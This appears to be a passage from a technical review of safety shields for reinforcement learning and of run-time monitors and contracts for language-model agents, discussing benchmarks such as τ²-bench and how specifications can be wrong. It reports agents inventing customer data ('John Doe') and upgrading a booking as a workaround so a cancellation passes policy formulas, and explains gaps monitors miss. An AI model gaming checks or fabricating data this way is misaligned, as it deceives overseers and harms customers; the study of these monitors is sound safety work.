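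*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that its shield permits essentially every safe policy. The two results are compatible because this shield requires the policy to choose both an action and how to divide its *violation budget*, the remaining probability with which it may break the constraint, across the possible outcomes. Before the coin toss, the policy could assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then allow reckless actions only in the left room.

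The method does not need exact probabilities. For each state s and action a, it uses an *uncertainty set* P(s, a) of probability distributions over next states, any of which might be the real one. It first computes β(s), the risk that remains in state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the real probabilities are as bad as the sets allow. If s already breaks the constraint, β(s) = 1. Otherwise

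β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The right-hand side is the *robust Bellman operator*. The program applies it repeatedly until the values settle. An upper bound on β also works, provided that applying the operator once more does not increase it anywhere.

While the agent runs, it holds a budget y, which starts at the limit p. With each action it assigns a new budget v(s′) to every possible next state, and the shield accepts the choice if

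v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, and max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

The lower bound ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget, and the other condition ensures that the expected budget never grows, even in the worst case.

Suppose the command `move(f)` sends a file to tape in one step but sometimes loses it. Samples put the probability of a loss between 0.01 and 0.03, with 0.02 as the best single estimate. The limit p is 0.05, and the agent can always switch to a slower method that loses nothing. A lost file has a budget of 1, so after one successful move the remaining budget y′ must satisfy 0.03 + 0.97 · y′ ≤ 0.05, which gives y′ ≈ 0.021. This is less than 0.03, so the shield blocks a second move. (It would still let the agent choose at random between moving the file and using the slow method, with a small enough chance of moving it.)

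| Loss probability that the shield assumes | Budget after one move | Budget after two moves | Moves permitted | Risk if the real probability is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, the worst case | 0.021 | not allowed | 1 | 3.0 per cent |
| 0.02, the point estimate | 0.031 | 0.011 | 2 | 5.9 per cent |

The shield built on the point estimate breaks the limit of 5 per cent, although its calculation is correct and its estimate is reasonable.

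Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the robust shield is *sound* and, under some technical conditions, *approximately optimal*. Soundness means that if β is at most p in the initial state, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk within p, whichever probabilities in the uncertainty sets are the real ones. Approximate optimality means that for every policy that is safe in all those cases, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost the same reward, and exactly the same if β is exact. If the sets contain the real probabilities, the shield is also sound in the real environment. The reward also approaches that of the best safe policy as more data make the sets smaller.

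They tested the shield in simulations of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. In Pacman, the probability of meeting the ghost had to stay below 5 per cent, or 50 per cent in a version where Pacman sometimes slips. Shields built on point estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their policies tended to earn high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit. With too few samples in the slippery version, the uncertainty sets were so wide that no robust shield could meet it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a 5 per cent risk precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are.

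### What confidence adds

The uncertainty sets come from samples, and samples can mislead. The guarantee is therefore *probably approximately correct*: with a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent, the sets contain the real probabilities, and then the risk is at most p. If the limit is 5 per cent and the confidence 95 per cent, the overall probability of a violation in a single run can be as high as

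0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975

or nearly 10 per cent. The two kinds of risk behave differently over time. Chance failures vary from run to run, but if the samples were misleading, every run with that shield may exceed the limit.

A clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose that `move` has never lost a file in 1,000 independent trials. If it really fails with probability q, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent at

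q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.3 per cent per use. Over 100 uses, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent gives a chance of at least one failure of

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The agent would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to bring this figure below 1 per cent. The trials would not be independent if, for example, they all used the same new cartridge.

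Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals with both a lower and an upper limit, which raises the bound to about 0.37 per cent. A real model also has many uncertain transitions. For 95 per cent confidence that the intervals for 1,000 transitions all hold, the union bound allows each interval an error probability of only 0.00005, which raises the bound after 1,000 clean trials to about 1.05 per cent.

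Samples alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the *graph* of the environment (which transitions can occur) is known, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent, and the lower bounds for the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 99 per cent, any other outcome would have a probability below the minimum and is therefore ruled out.

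Trying `move` thousands of times on real files to collect the samples would cause the harm that the shield should prevent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, so in their experiments the guarantee covers the simulator's probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probabilities during training, with a known graph, and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield can then prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and pick any action at random, which gives up some safety during training for a better model.

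With the shield, the final policies crashed in about 4 per cent of episodes in a task near a gravity well, compared with 99 per cent without it. But this shield looks ahead only a fixed number of steps. In another task, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. No episodes ended badly when the shield looked ahead 100 steps, but with a look-ahead of 75 steps, 40.1 per cent did, the same share as without a shield.

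### When the agent sees only part of the state

So far the shield has had access to the current state. If the backup program doesn't report whether it succeeded, the shield has to track a *belief support*, the set of all states consistent with the agent's actions and observations. After a backup, this set contains one state with a copy and one without. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in both states, so it blocks `delete` until the agent has read the tape and found the copy.

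The right action may depend on something observed long before. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, give the example of a robot flying toward a wall with two doors, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It learns its height only once, from a beacon whose reading is either 1 too high or 1 too low. The robot remembers the reading, adjusts it for its own later movements, and steers until the adjusted value is 1.5. Its real height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and there is a door at each, so it passes safely without learning which door it used. Remembering only that its height was between 0.5 and 2.5 would be a correct over-approximation, but too coarse to prove the flight safe, because part of that range is wall. Their program works out what the robot must remember and then solves the game. It settled 29 of 30 test problems, with a median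 time of 15.6 seconds.

Shields based on belief supports can take a long time to compute, because a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the environment into regions, compute a shield for each and permit only actions that all the shields allow. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the separate shields took 27 minutes.

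Their shields need only the model's graph, not its probabilities. Carr and colleagues point out that a shielded agent may break its constraint if that graph differs from the real one. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that a backup fails silently, the belief support after a reported success contains only states with a copy, so the shield permits `delete` even if the backup failed.

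### What every shield takes for granted

The state abstraction must keep everything that affects safety. In Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave out the coins, which could be in any of 2²⁸ arrangements, and keep only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost. This leaves 4,624 states. The abstraction is correct because the coins don't affect how the ghost moves. If the ghost moved faster when few coins were left, the same abstraction would group dangerous situations with harmless ones, and the shield's calculation would not be valid for either.

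The environment must also stay as it was. Brorholt and colleagues state this assumption, and collecting more data from the old environment does not remove the need for it. Suppose a second server starts sending files to the disk, so that two can arrive in an hour. An agent with a full disk and two backed-up files deletes them, as the shield requires, and two new files fill the disk again. The agent now has no free slots and no backups, which is the state the shield was supposed to rule out.

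The shield can at least detect this change, because the abstraction ruled out two arrivals in an hour. But Alshiekh and colleagues count any run that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, since no shield can guarantee safety in a world outside its model. Their shield therefore permits every action from then on. Whoever deploys such a shield should make it raise an alarm or stop the agent at that point.

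Finally, the constraint must be right, because a shield can make the effects of a bad one worse. In the disk example, the shield permits only `backup` when there is one free slot and there are no backups. If only confidential letters are left to copy, the shield forces the agent to copy them to the shared tape, even if its policy had learned not to.

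## Contracts and run-time checks for language-model agents

A shield needs a formal model of everything that affects safety. Developers rarely have one for an agent that changes flight bookings or edits files through dozens of software tools. They can still write down what each tool requires and which sequences of calls are forbidden, and let a *monitor* check every call before it runs. Unlike a shield, a typical monitor considers only the next call.

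### Watching the facts that a plan still needs

The idea is nearly as old as STRIPS. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, the program that carried out STRIPS plans on the robot. It executes only the part of a plan that the task still requires. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which shows the facts that each action adds and the later actions that need them. From this table the executor can read off what the rest of the plan depends on at any point. For the plan "backup, then delete", with a backup as a precondition of deletion, the result is:

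| Point in the plan | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Before `backup(paper)` | `exists(paper)`, `tape_online` |
| Before `delete(paper)` | `exists(paper)`, `backed_up(paper)` |
| End | `paper` is no longer on the disk |

Before each step, the executor finds the latest row whose facts are all true and continues from there. If someone has already backed up `paper`, it skips to the deletion. If a colleague reuses the tape after the backup, only the top row holds, so the executor repeats the backup. If the drive is also offline, no row holds and the agent needs a new plan. But if the drive goes offline after a successful backup, the agent can still delete the file, because deletion does not use the tape.

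This works only if the agent notices that a fact has changed. It also leaves out facts that matter for safety but not for the remaining steps. Suppose the agent has to remove both files, and the second backup overwrites the copy of `paper`. The only step left is `delete(notes)`, which needs `notes` and its copy, so the executor continues even though `paper` is permanently lost. The safety constraint therefore needs a separate check.

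The executor can also fail when the plan is right. In 1997, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center modeled part of the plan executor in Remote Agent, a planning system for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, and checked it with the model checker Spin. They found five errors. In one, a process checked whether anything had changed and then slept until the next change, so it could miss a change that came in between. In May 1999, while Remote Agent was controlling the probe in flight, it failed to switch off the engine when its plan required it, because two processes had deadlocked. The same kind of gap between checking and sleeping had caused the deadlock, in code that the team had not checked with Spin. NASA restarted the experiment a few days later and completed it.

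### Rules about calls and their order

In a language-model agent, a language model executes the plan and may depart from it at any step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a proof about the plan with a monitor that checks the agent's actions.

Their system uses two sorts of rules. A *tool contract* consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its results. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A *policy specification* is a logical formula about the whole sequence of calls. One airline policy forbids cancelling a reservation if any of its flights has already departed. As a formula about calls c and c′, this becomes

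∀ c : `cancel` ∃ c′ : `no_flown` . c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The formula allows a cancellation only if an earlier call to the tool `no_flown` returned "true" for the same reservation. Other formulas constrain the flow of data. One requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot make up a number.

Like "sometime-before" in PDDL3, the formula about departed flights accepts an earlier check even if its result no longer holds when the agent acts.

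### Proving a cancellation plan

The language model writes its plan in a small programming language before it calls any tool. The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are mostly tool calls. An edge can have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the agent takes that edge.

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The policy requires the check for departed flights and, in this simplified version, a booking no more than 24 hours old. The model proposes this plan:

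1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute `hrs`, the number of hours since the booking.
3. If `hrs` ≤ 24, cancel the reservation and finish. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.

Soteria turns the plan into proof conditions for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. For each stage s it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that can be true there, given the guards on the way and the postconditions of the calls so far. At the cancellation, for instance, Σ includes `hrs` ≤ 24. Dafny then tries to prove three things:

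- Every call meets its contract. If a call with inputs v has guard g and precondition P, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P(v).
- The plan never gets stuck. Each stage must be reachable, and Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where g₁ to gₙ are the guards on the edges out of s. Here the guards are `hrs` ≤ 24 and `hrs` > 24, and one of them is always true.
- Every path to an end point satisfies every policy formula.

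To check the policy formulas, Soteria adds a step counter, a log of calls to each relevant tool, and a record of which results each variable came from, all of which exist only in the proof. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log for `cancel` has one entry and the log for `no_flown` has none. The formula requires an earlier `no_flown` call, so Dafny rejects the plan, and the language model receives the error message and tries again.

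The proof succeeds only if the plan includes the missing call to `no_flown` and the guard on the cancellation also requires that the call returned "true". Without that condition, the call could return "false" and the plan would still cancel the reservation after a flight had left.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the proof then uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no plan passes in time, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor.

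### What happens at run time

During execution, the language model sees the remaining steps of the plan but may choose any tool. The monitor adds each proposed call to the record of past calls and tests the formulas on the result. It needs no theorem prover for this, because the record is finite and its values are known. With the corrected plan, a run might go as follows:

| Proposed call | Outcome |
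|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | Allowed |
| `cancel` RES123 | Blocked, because no `no_flown` call for RES123 has returned "true" |
| `no_flown` for RES123 | Allowed; returns "true" |
| Compute the hours since the booking | Allowed; returns 12 |
| `cancel` RES123 | Allowed; the reservation is cancelled |

After the block, the model is given the rule it would have broken and has access to the plan's next step. A stricter mode permits only calls that the plan provides for, so it would also reject a harmless unplanned call, such as looking up a second reservation just before the cancellation.

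After each call, the monitor tests the tool's postcondition. If `cancel` returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", Soteria aborts the run, because the contract is wrong and any proof that used it can't be relied on, but the tool has already acted by then. The test also covers only what the contract mentions and the tool reports. In the PocketOS accident, a contract for `volumeDelete` that guaranteed only the removal of the volume would have held even though the call also deleted the backups.

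Rules that require an action are harder to enforce than rules that forbid one. One formula for file tasks requires the agent to read back every file it writes. The proof can show that every path through the plan includes this step. But if the agent departs from the plan, the monitor can detect the omission only when the agent declares the task finished.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks. The 50 airline and 114 retail tasks come from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The other 43 come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, and involve files, documents and the command line. The comparison covered four alternatives:

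- an agent that has the policy in its prompt but no monitor;
- NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judges each call;
- the rule-based monitor that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) presented in *AgentSpec*;
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, another run-time checker.

The table shows the *safe success rate*, the percentage of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. "Best other" is the best of the four alternatives in each case.

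| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

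Soteria had no rule violations in any of these runs, whereas each alternative had some. However, the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so this result shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. The rules were also not fixed before the test, because He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

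One of their examples shows how the formulas might still allow a policy violation. An agent without a monitor had to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both. The agent received full marks on the benchmark, but He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. An earlier lookup showing business class is one of several ways to satisfy the eligibility formula. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the check for departed flights would therefore satisfy both cancellation formulas.

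On Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini with AgentSpec broke no rule in 93 per cent of tasks but safely completed none. Soteria's safe-completion rates ranged from 9.3 to 18.6 per cent, or four to eight of the 43 tasks. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks but broke a rule in eight of them. Many of these rules are precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it, so breaking one does not necessarily cause harm.

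To see which parts of the system matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proof | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

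Most of the improvement comes from the monitor, and very little comes from the proof alone. The plan may still matter a great deal, because a blocked agent can return to it. The study did not test the same monitor without a plan, so it cannot separate their effects. Some of the gain in retail has little to do with safety. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange.

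With 50 airline tasks and one attempt at each, one task changes a score by two percentage points. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria completed an average of 50.8 per cent of tasks and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still had about four rule violations per run, while Soteria had none. For this model, the evidence that Soteria reduces violations of the written rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks. Soteria also costs two to seven times as much per airline task as the same model without a monitor, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

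### The verifier tax

Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *The Verifier Tax*, which uses τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the Triad-Safety version, the model plans, proposes an action, and then acts as a verifier by checking the action against the policy. According to the paper, verifiers intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but the rate of safely completed tasks stayed below 5 per cent in most settings.

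| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and Triad-Safety did not lower it in any of the four cases. The problem was that enforcement achieved so little. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

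Most violations in retail involved invented data. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent made up the name "John Doe" and the postal code 12345 and looked them up. The tool found an account, and the agent completed the task. This agent had no verifier, so it cannot have invented the details to get around a block. An audit found such *integrity* violations in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94 per cent of forbidden actions, unless the verifier missed most of the violations the audit counted.

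The verifier was the same small language model in another role, and after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so the verifier was not a monitor in the strict sense. This happened in only 28 runs, and Sah and colleagues calculate that ending those runs instead would have changed almost nothing. In these runs the verifier gave the same reason all three times, and the agent never found a way around that objection.

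Sah and colleagues propose replacing the verifier's judgment with a program that rejects any identifier not found in earlier tool results. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, similarly accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. But checking the account number against tool results is not enough in the "John Doe" case, because the number was a genuine result once the lookup had succeeded. A rule must also trace the name and postal code back to the customer, and formulas about data flow can express this requirement.

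### When a block helps and when it hurts

Most tool calls only read information, and checking those has little effect on success. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' runs on τ-bench with reference solutions. Calls that change data made up 14 to 18 per cent of steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, while each extra or missing read cut them by 19 per cent. The difference is partly due to the scoring, since τ-bench scores a run by the final state of the database, which a read cannot alter.

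The same scoring explains how blocking an action can raise the success rate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline tools that carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Reddy et al. added four *gates*, small programs that read the database before a change and reject the change if it breaks a rule. A gate checks the current state, so it does not rely on the result of an earlier check still being true or on what the customer claims. In one task, a customer lies to obtain a cancellation. The versions with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates did so in at most one of 16.

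With the gates, the success rate across all 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat of the test found almost the same increase. The forbidden change would have made the task fail anyway, so blocking it gave the agent another chance to complete the task. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

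Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which correctly blocked 161 requests. The baggage gate blocked 42 requests, but 40 of those were for changes that the reference solution includes, and success rose when the researchers removed the gate. In retail, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests, gates brought no improvement. One retail gate had a bug that also blocked corrected requests. Some agents also failed to recover from a correct block. In one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

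These gates let a call through if they crash, so the guarantee holds only while they run without errors. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation the agent receives after a block. Reddy and colleagues did not test blocks without explanations. NOMOS gives the same kind of feedback, returning the rule and the policy sentence behind it.

Blocking an action has a clearer drawback when it ends the task. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. Wang and colleagues tried such rules on a simulated household robot. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything unless it is on a list of objects that may get wet. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of dangerous instructions, depending on the type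 of danger. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe instructions fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A list of permitted objects can cause such a drop, because the rule also stops the robot from watering a houseplant that is missing from the list.

Rules can also conflict. One may require a check before every change, while another forbids the tool that performs the check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles its rules into automata and tests in advance whether all of them can apply and hold at the same time.

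### Offering a permitted alternative

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is still writing a call. A constraint solver tests whether adding the call to the record so far would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back to an earlier point in the text, penalizes the rejected continuation and has the model generate another. For example, an agent about to open an order can be led to ask for the customer's email address first. Commercial providers do not give access to the generation process, so for their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for a new one. If every attempt fails, Agent-C returns an error and the agent does nothing.

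Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after a call returned by Agent-C is added. By induction, no run contains a violation. The table gives their τ-bench results for Qwen3-32B, an open model. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether the agent follows the policy.

| Protection | Retail: runs without violations | Retail: safe success | Airline: runs without violations | Airline: safe success |
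|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard prevented many violations in retail but cut safe successes by more than half. AgentSpec, set to reject forbidden calls rather than end the task, raised safe success in both domains. Agent-C did much better than AgentSpec in retail but slightly worse on airline tasks. Its lead in retail may come from the alternatives it generates, but its rules, unlike AgentSpec's, can also refer to data such as the owner of an order. Safe success rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were asked to generate a new call instead of having part of the call rewritten.

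Here too, the proof depends on how accurately the rules encode the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, Agent-C could approve a refund to someone else's gift card and still report full compliance.

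Some of the failures in these studies come from errors in the benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues found reference solutions in τ-bench that break the policy, such as exchanging a product for an identical one. If a monitor blocks that exchange, the agent fails the task because it followed the policy. Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, and Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of airline tasks, but Kamath and colleagues and Sah and colleagues used the original τ-bench.

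### How much the evidence can support

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in language-model agents. They graded nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. Seven claims received Very Low, which means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The claims about enforcement are all in this group:

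| Claim | Basis | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor can warn of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces the safe success rate | *The Verifier Tax* | Very Low |

The last claim goes beyond its source, because safe success in *The Verifier Tax* was no lower with Triad-Safety than without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues also write that agents invented identifiers after the verifier had blocked the legitimate route, but the agent that produced "John Doe" was not being blocked. They are still right that stopping individual actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

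The ratings would be even lower under GRADE's usual standard, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High and subtract from there, while GRADE starts observational studies at Low. They searched for studies in May 2026, before the papers by He and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues were published. Those papers add evidence that blocking can raise safe success, but both use the same airline benchmark, so they do little to show that the effect extends to other kinds of work.

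*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) uses a single rule to block every change to the data until the agent has logged a successful verification. Unauthorized changes fell to zero, and the agent completed 49 per cent of its tasks.

Companies have begun to use run-time protection in their products, though not all of it is deterministic. Dantas and colleagues report that Meta runs a system called LlamaFirewall in production. It combines a detector for manipulative prompts, an audit of the agent's reasoning and a static analysis of the code the agent writes. In a test, it cut the success rate of attacks on agents by 90 per cent, to 1.75 per cent.

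## Where formal models and specifications come from

Every guarantee so far depends on a formal model and a formal constraint. Planning experts traditionally write both by hand, and methods such as SAM learn an action model from records of past runs. Increasingly, developers have a language model write both from ordinary text. In PDDL, it writes a *domain file* with the action model and a *problem file* with the objects, the initial state and the goal. A classical planner then finds a plan and proves it sound. But the proof covers only the files, and there is no proof that the files match what the user wrote.

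### A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning

Suppose a user tells the disk agent, "Never delete a file unless there is a backup." The user means a backup of that same file, but the wording leaves this open. A language model might write any of three constraints, where f ranges over the files on the disk at the start:

| Version | Must hold in every state | Delete `paper` | Back up `paper`, delete `paper` | Back up `notes`, delete `paper` |
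|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | (∀f `exists(f)`) ∨ (∀f `backed_up(f)`) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Intended | ∀f (`exists(f)` ∨ `backed_up(f)`) | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Loose | (∀f `exists(f)`) ∨ (∃f `backed_up(f)`) | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

All three are well-formed, and a planner will work with any of them. Under the loose version, it may back up `notes` and then delete `paper`, destroying its only copy. This plan provably satisfies the constraint. The careful plan also has two steps, so the planner may choose either one.

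A developer could easily miss this mistake, because the loose version gives the right answer for the two plans most people would try first, the bare deletion and the careful plan.

### How often translations are right

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models write a problem file that correctly represents the request. They argue that running a planner and validating its plan cannot measure this, because a model can write a valid problem unrelated to the request. They instead compare each file with a correct reference.

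Two files can look different and still describe the same problem, so the test first adds to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states the agent can reach. It then checks whether a one-to-one renaming of objects makes the two files match. For example, in the disk model that requires a backup before each deletion, "`paper` is gone" and "`paper` is gone and has a backup" are the same goal, because the agent cannot reach one without the other.

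A program could parse 96.1 per cent of the files GPT-4o wrote, and a planner could solve 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The best model that Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned for the task got 34.2 per cent correct. Part of the problem was notation, as the models often gave objects types that the domain file did not use. Accuracy rose considerably when the evaluation ignored types.

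Two years later, the best models get nearly all of these problems right. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 Planetarium problems per setting, with up to two rounds of repair:

| Model | Correct without an example | Correct with one solved example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
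| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Repair explains little of the improvement. Without an example, GPT-5.5 already scored 93.2 per cent on its first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.7 per cent. However, a model that gets 60 out of 60 answers right could still have a true error rate of almost 5 per cent.

The task is also easier than most real ones, because Rosa and colleagues supplied a correct domain file and much of the text they used is already close to PDDL. On problems with durations and quantities, only 7 to 25 per cent of the files from the two stronger models matched the reference. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the files were compared on form as well as meaning.

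Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing the 2024 figures from Planetarium. Newer models have done better since, but the conclusion may well hold for the rules that people actually write. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares an established benchmark for translation into temporal logic with Virginia's driving code. The benchmark's requirements average 9 words, while the legal sections average 273. When four language models translated the same text, their formulas all had the same meaning for 86.7 per cent of the benchmark but only 25 per cent of the driving code.

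Even a short requirement can be unclear. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" doesn't specify whether passing through B on the way to A is allowed. Saha and colleagues' system produced formulas that met a necessary condition for correctness in 89 of the 106 legal sections they reviewed. The other 17 are therefore wrong, and some of the 89 may be too.

### Solving the task without keeping the rule

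Many systems instead report how often they solve the user's task. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models write both the domain file and the problem file. A coordinating model first turns the request into a structured summary, then drafts the two files and runs a planner. If something looks wrong, it uses a specialized prompt, for example to repair syntax, check the timing of events or check the request for missing constraints. It can do this up to four times.

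This raised GPT-5.4's success rate on one set of logistics problems from 49 to 100 per cent, and on the same kind of problem with disguised names from 7 to 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of these and similar problems with or without PDDL.

La Malfa and colleagues scored the plans by having GPT-5-mini compare each one with a reference answer. Repeating the scoring on identical results changed the success rate by as much as 12 percentage points. They also found doubtful reference answers. In the trip-planning tasks, a day of travel counts as a day in both cities, so a system that counts it only once fails.

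Even with better scoring, a correct plan would not show that the rule behind it is correct. A system that writes too loose a constraint still gets full marks if the planner happens to return the careful plan, but the user may lose a file on the next request.

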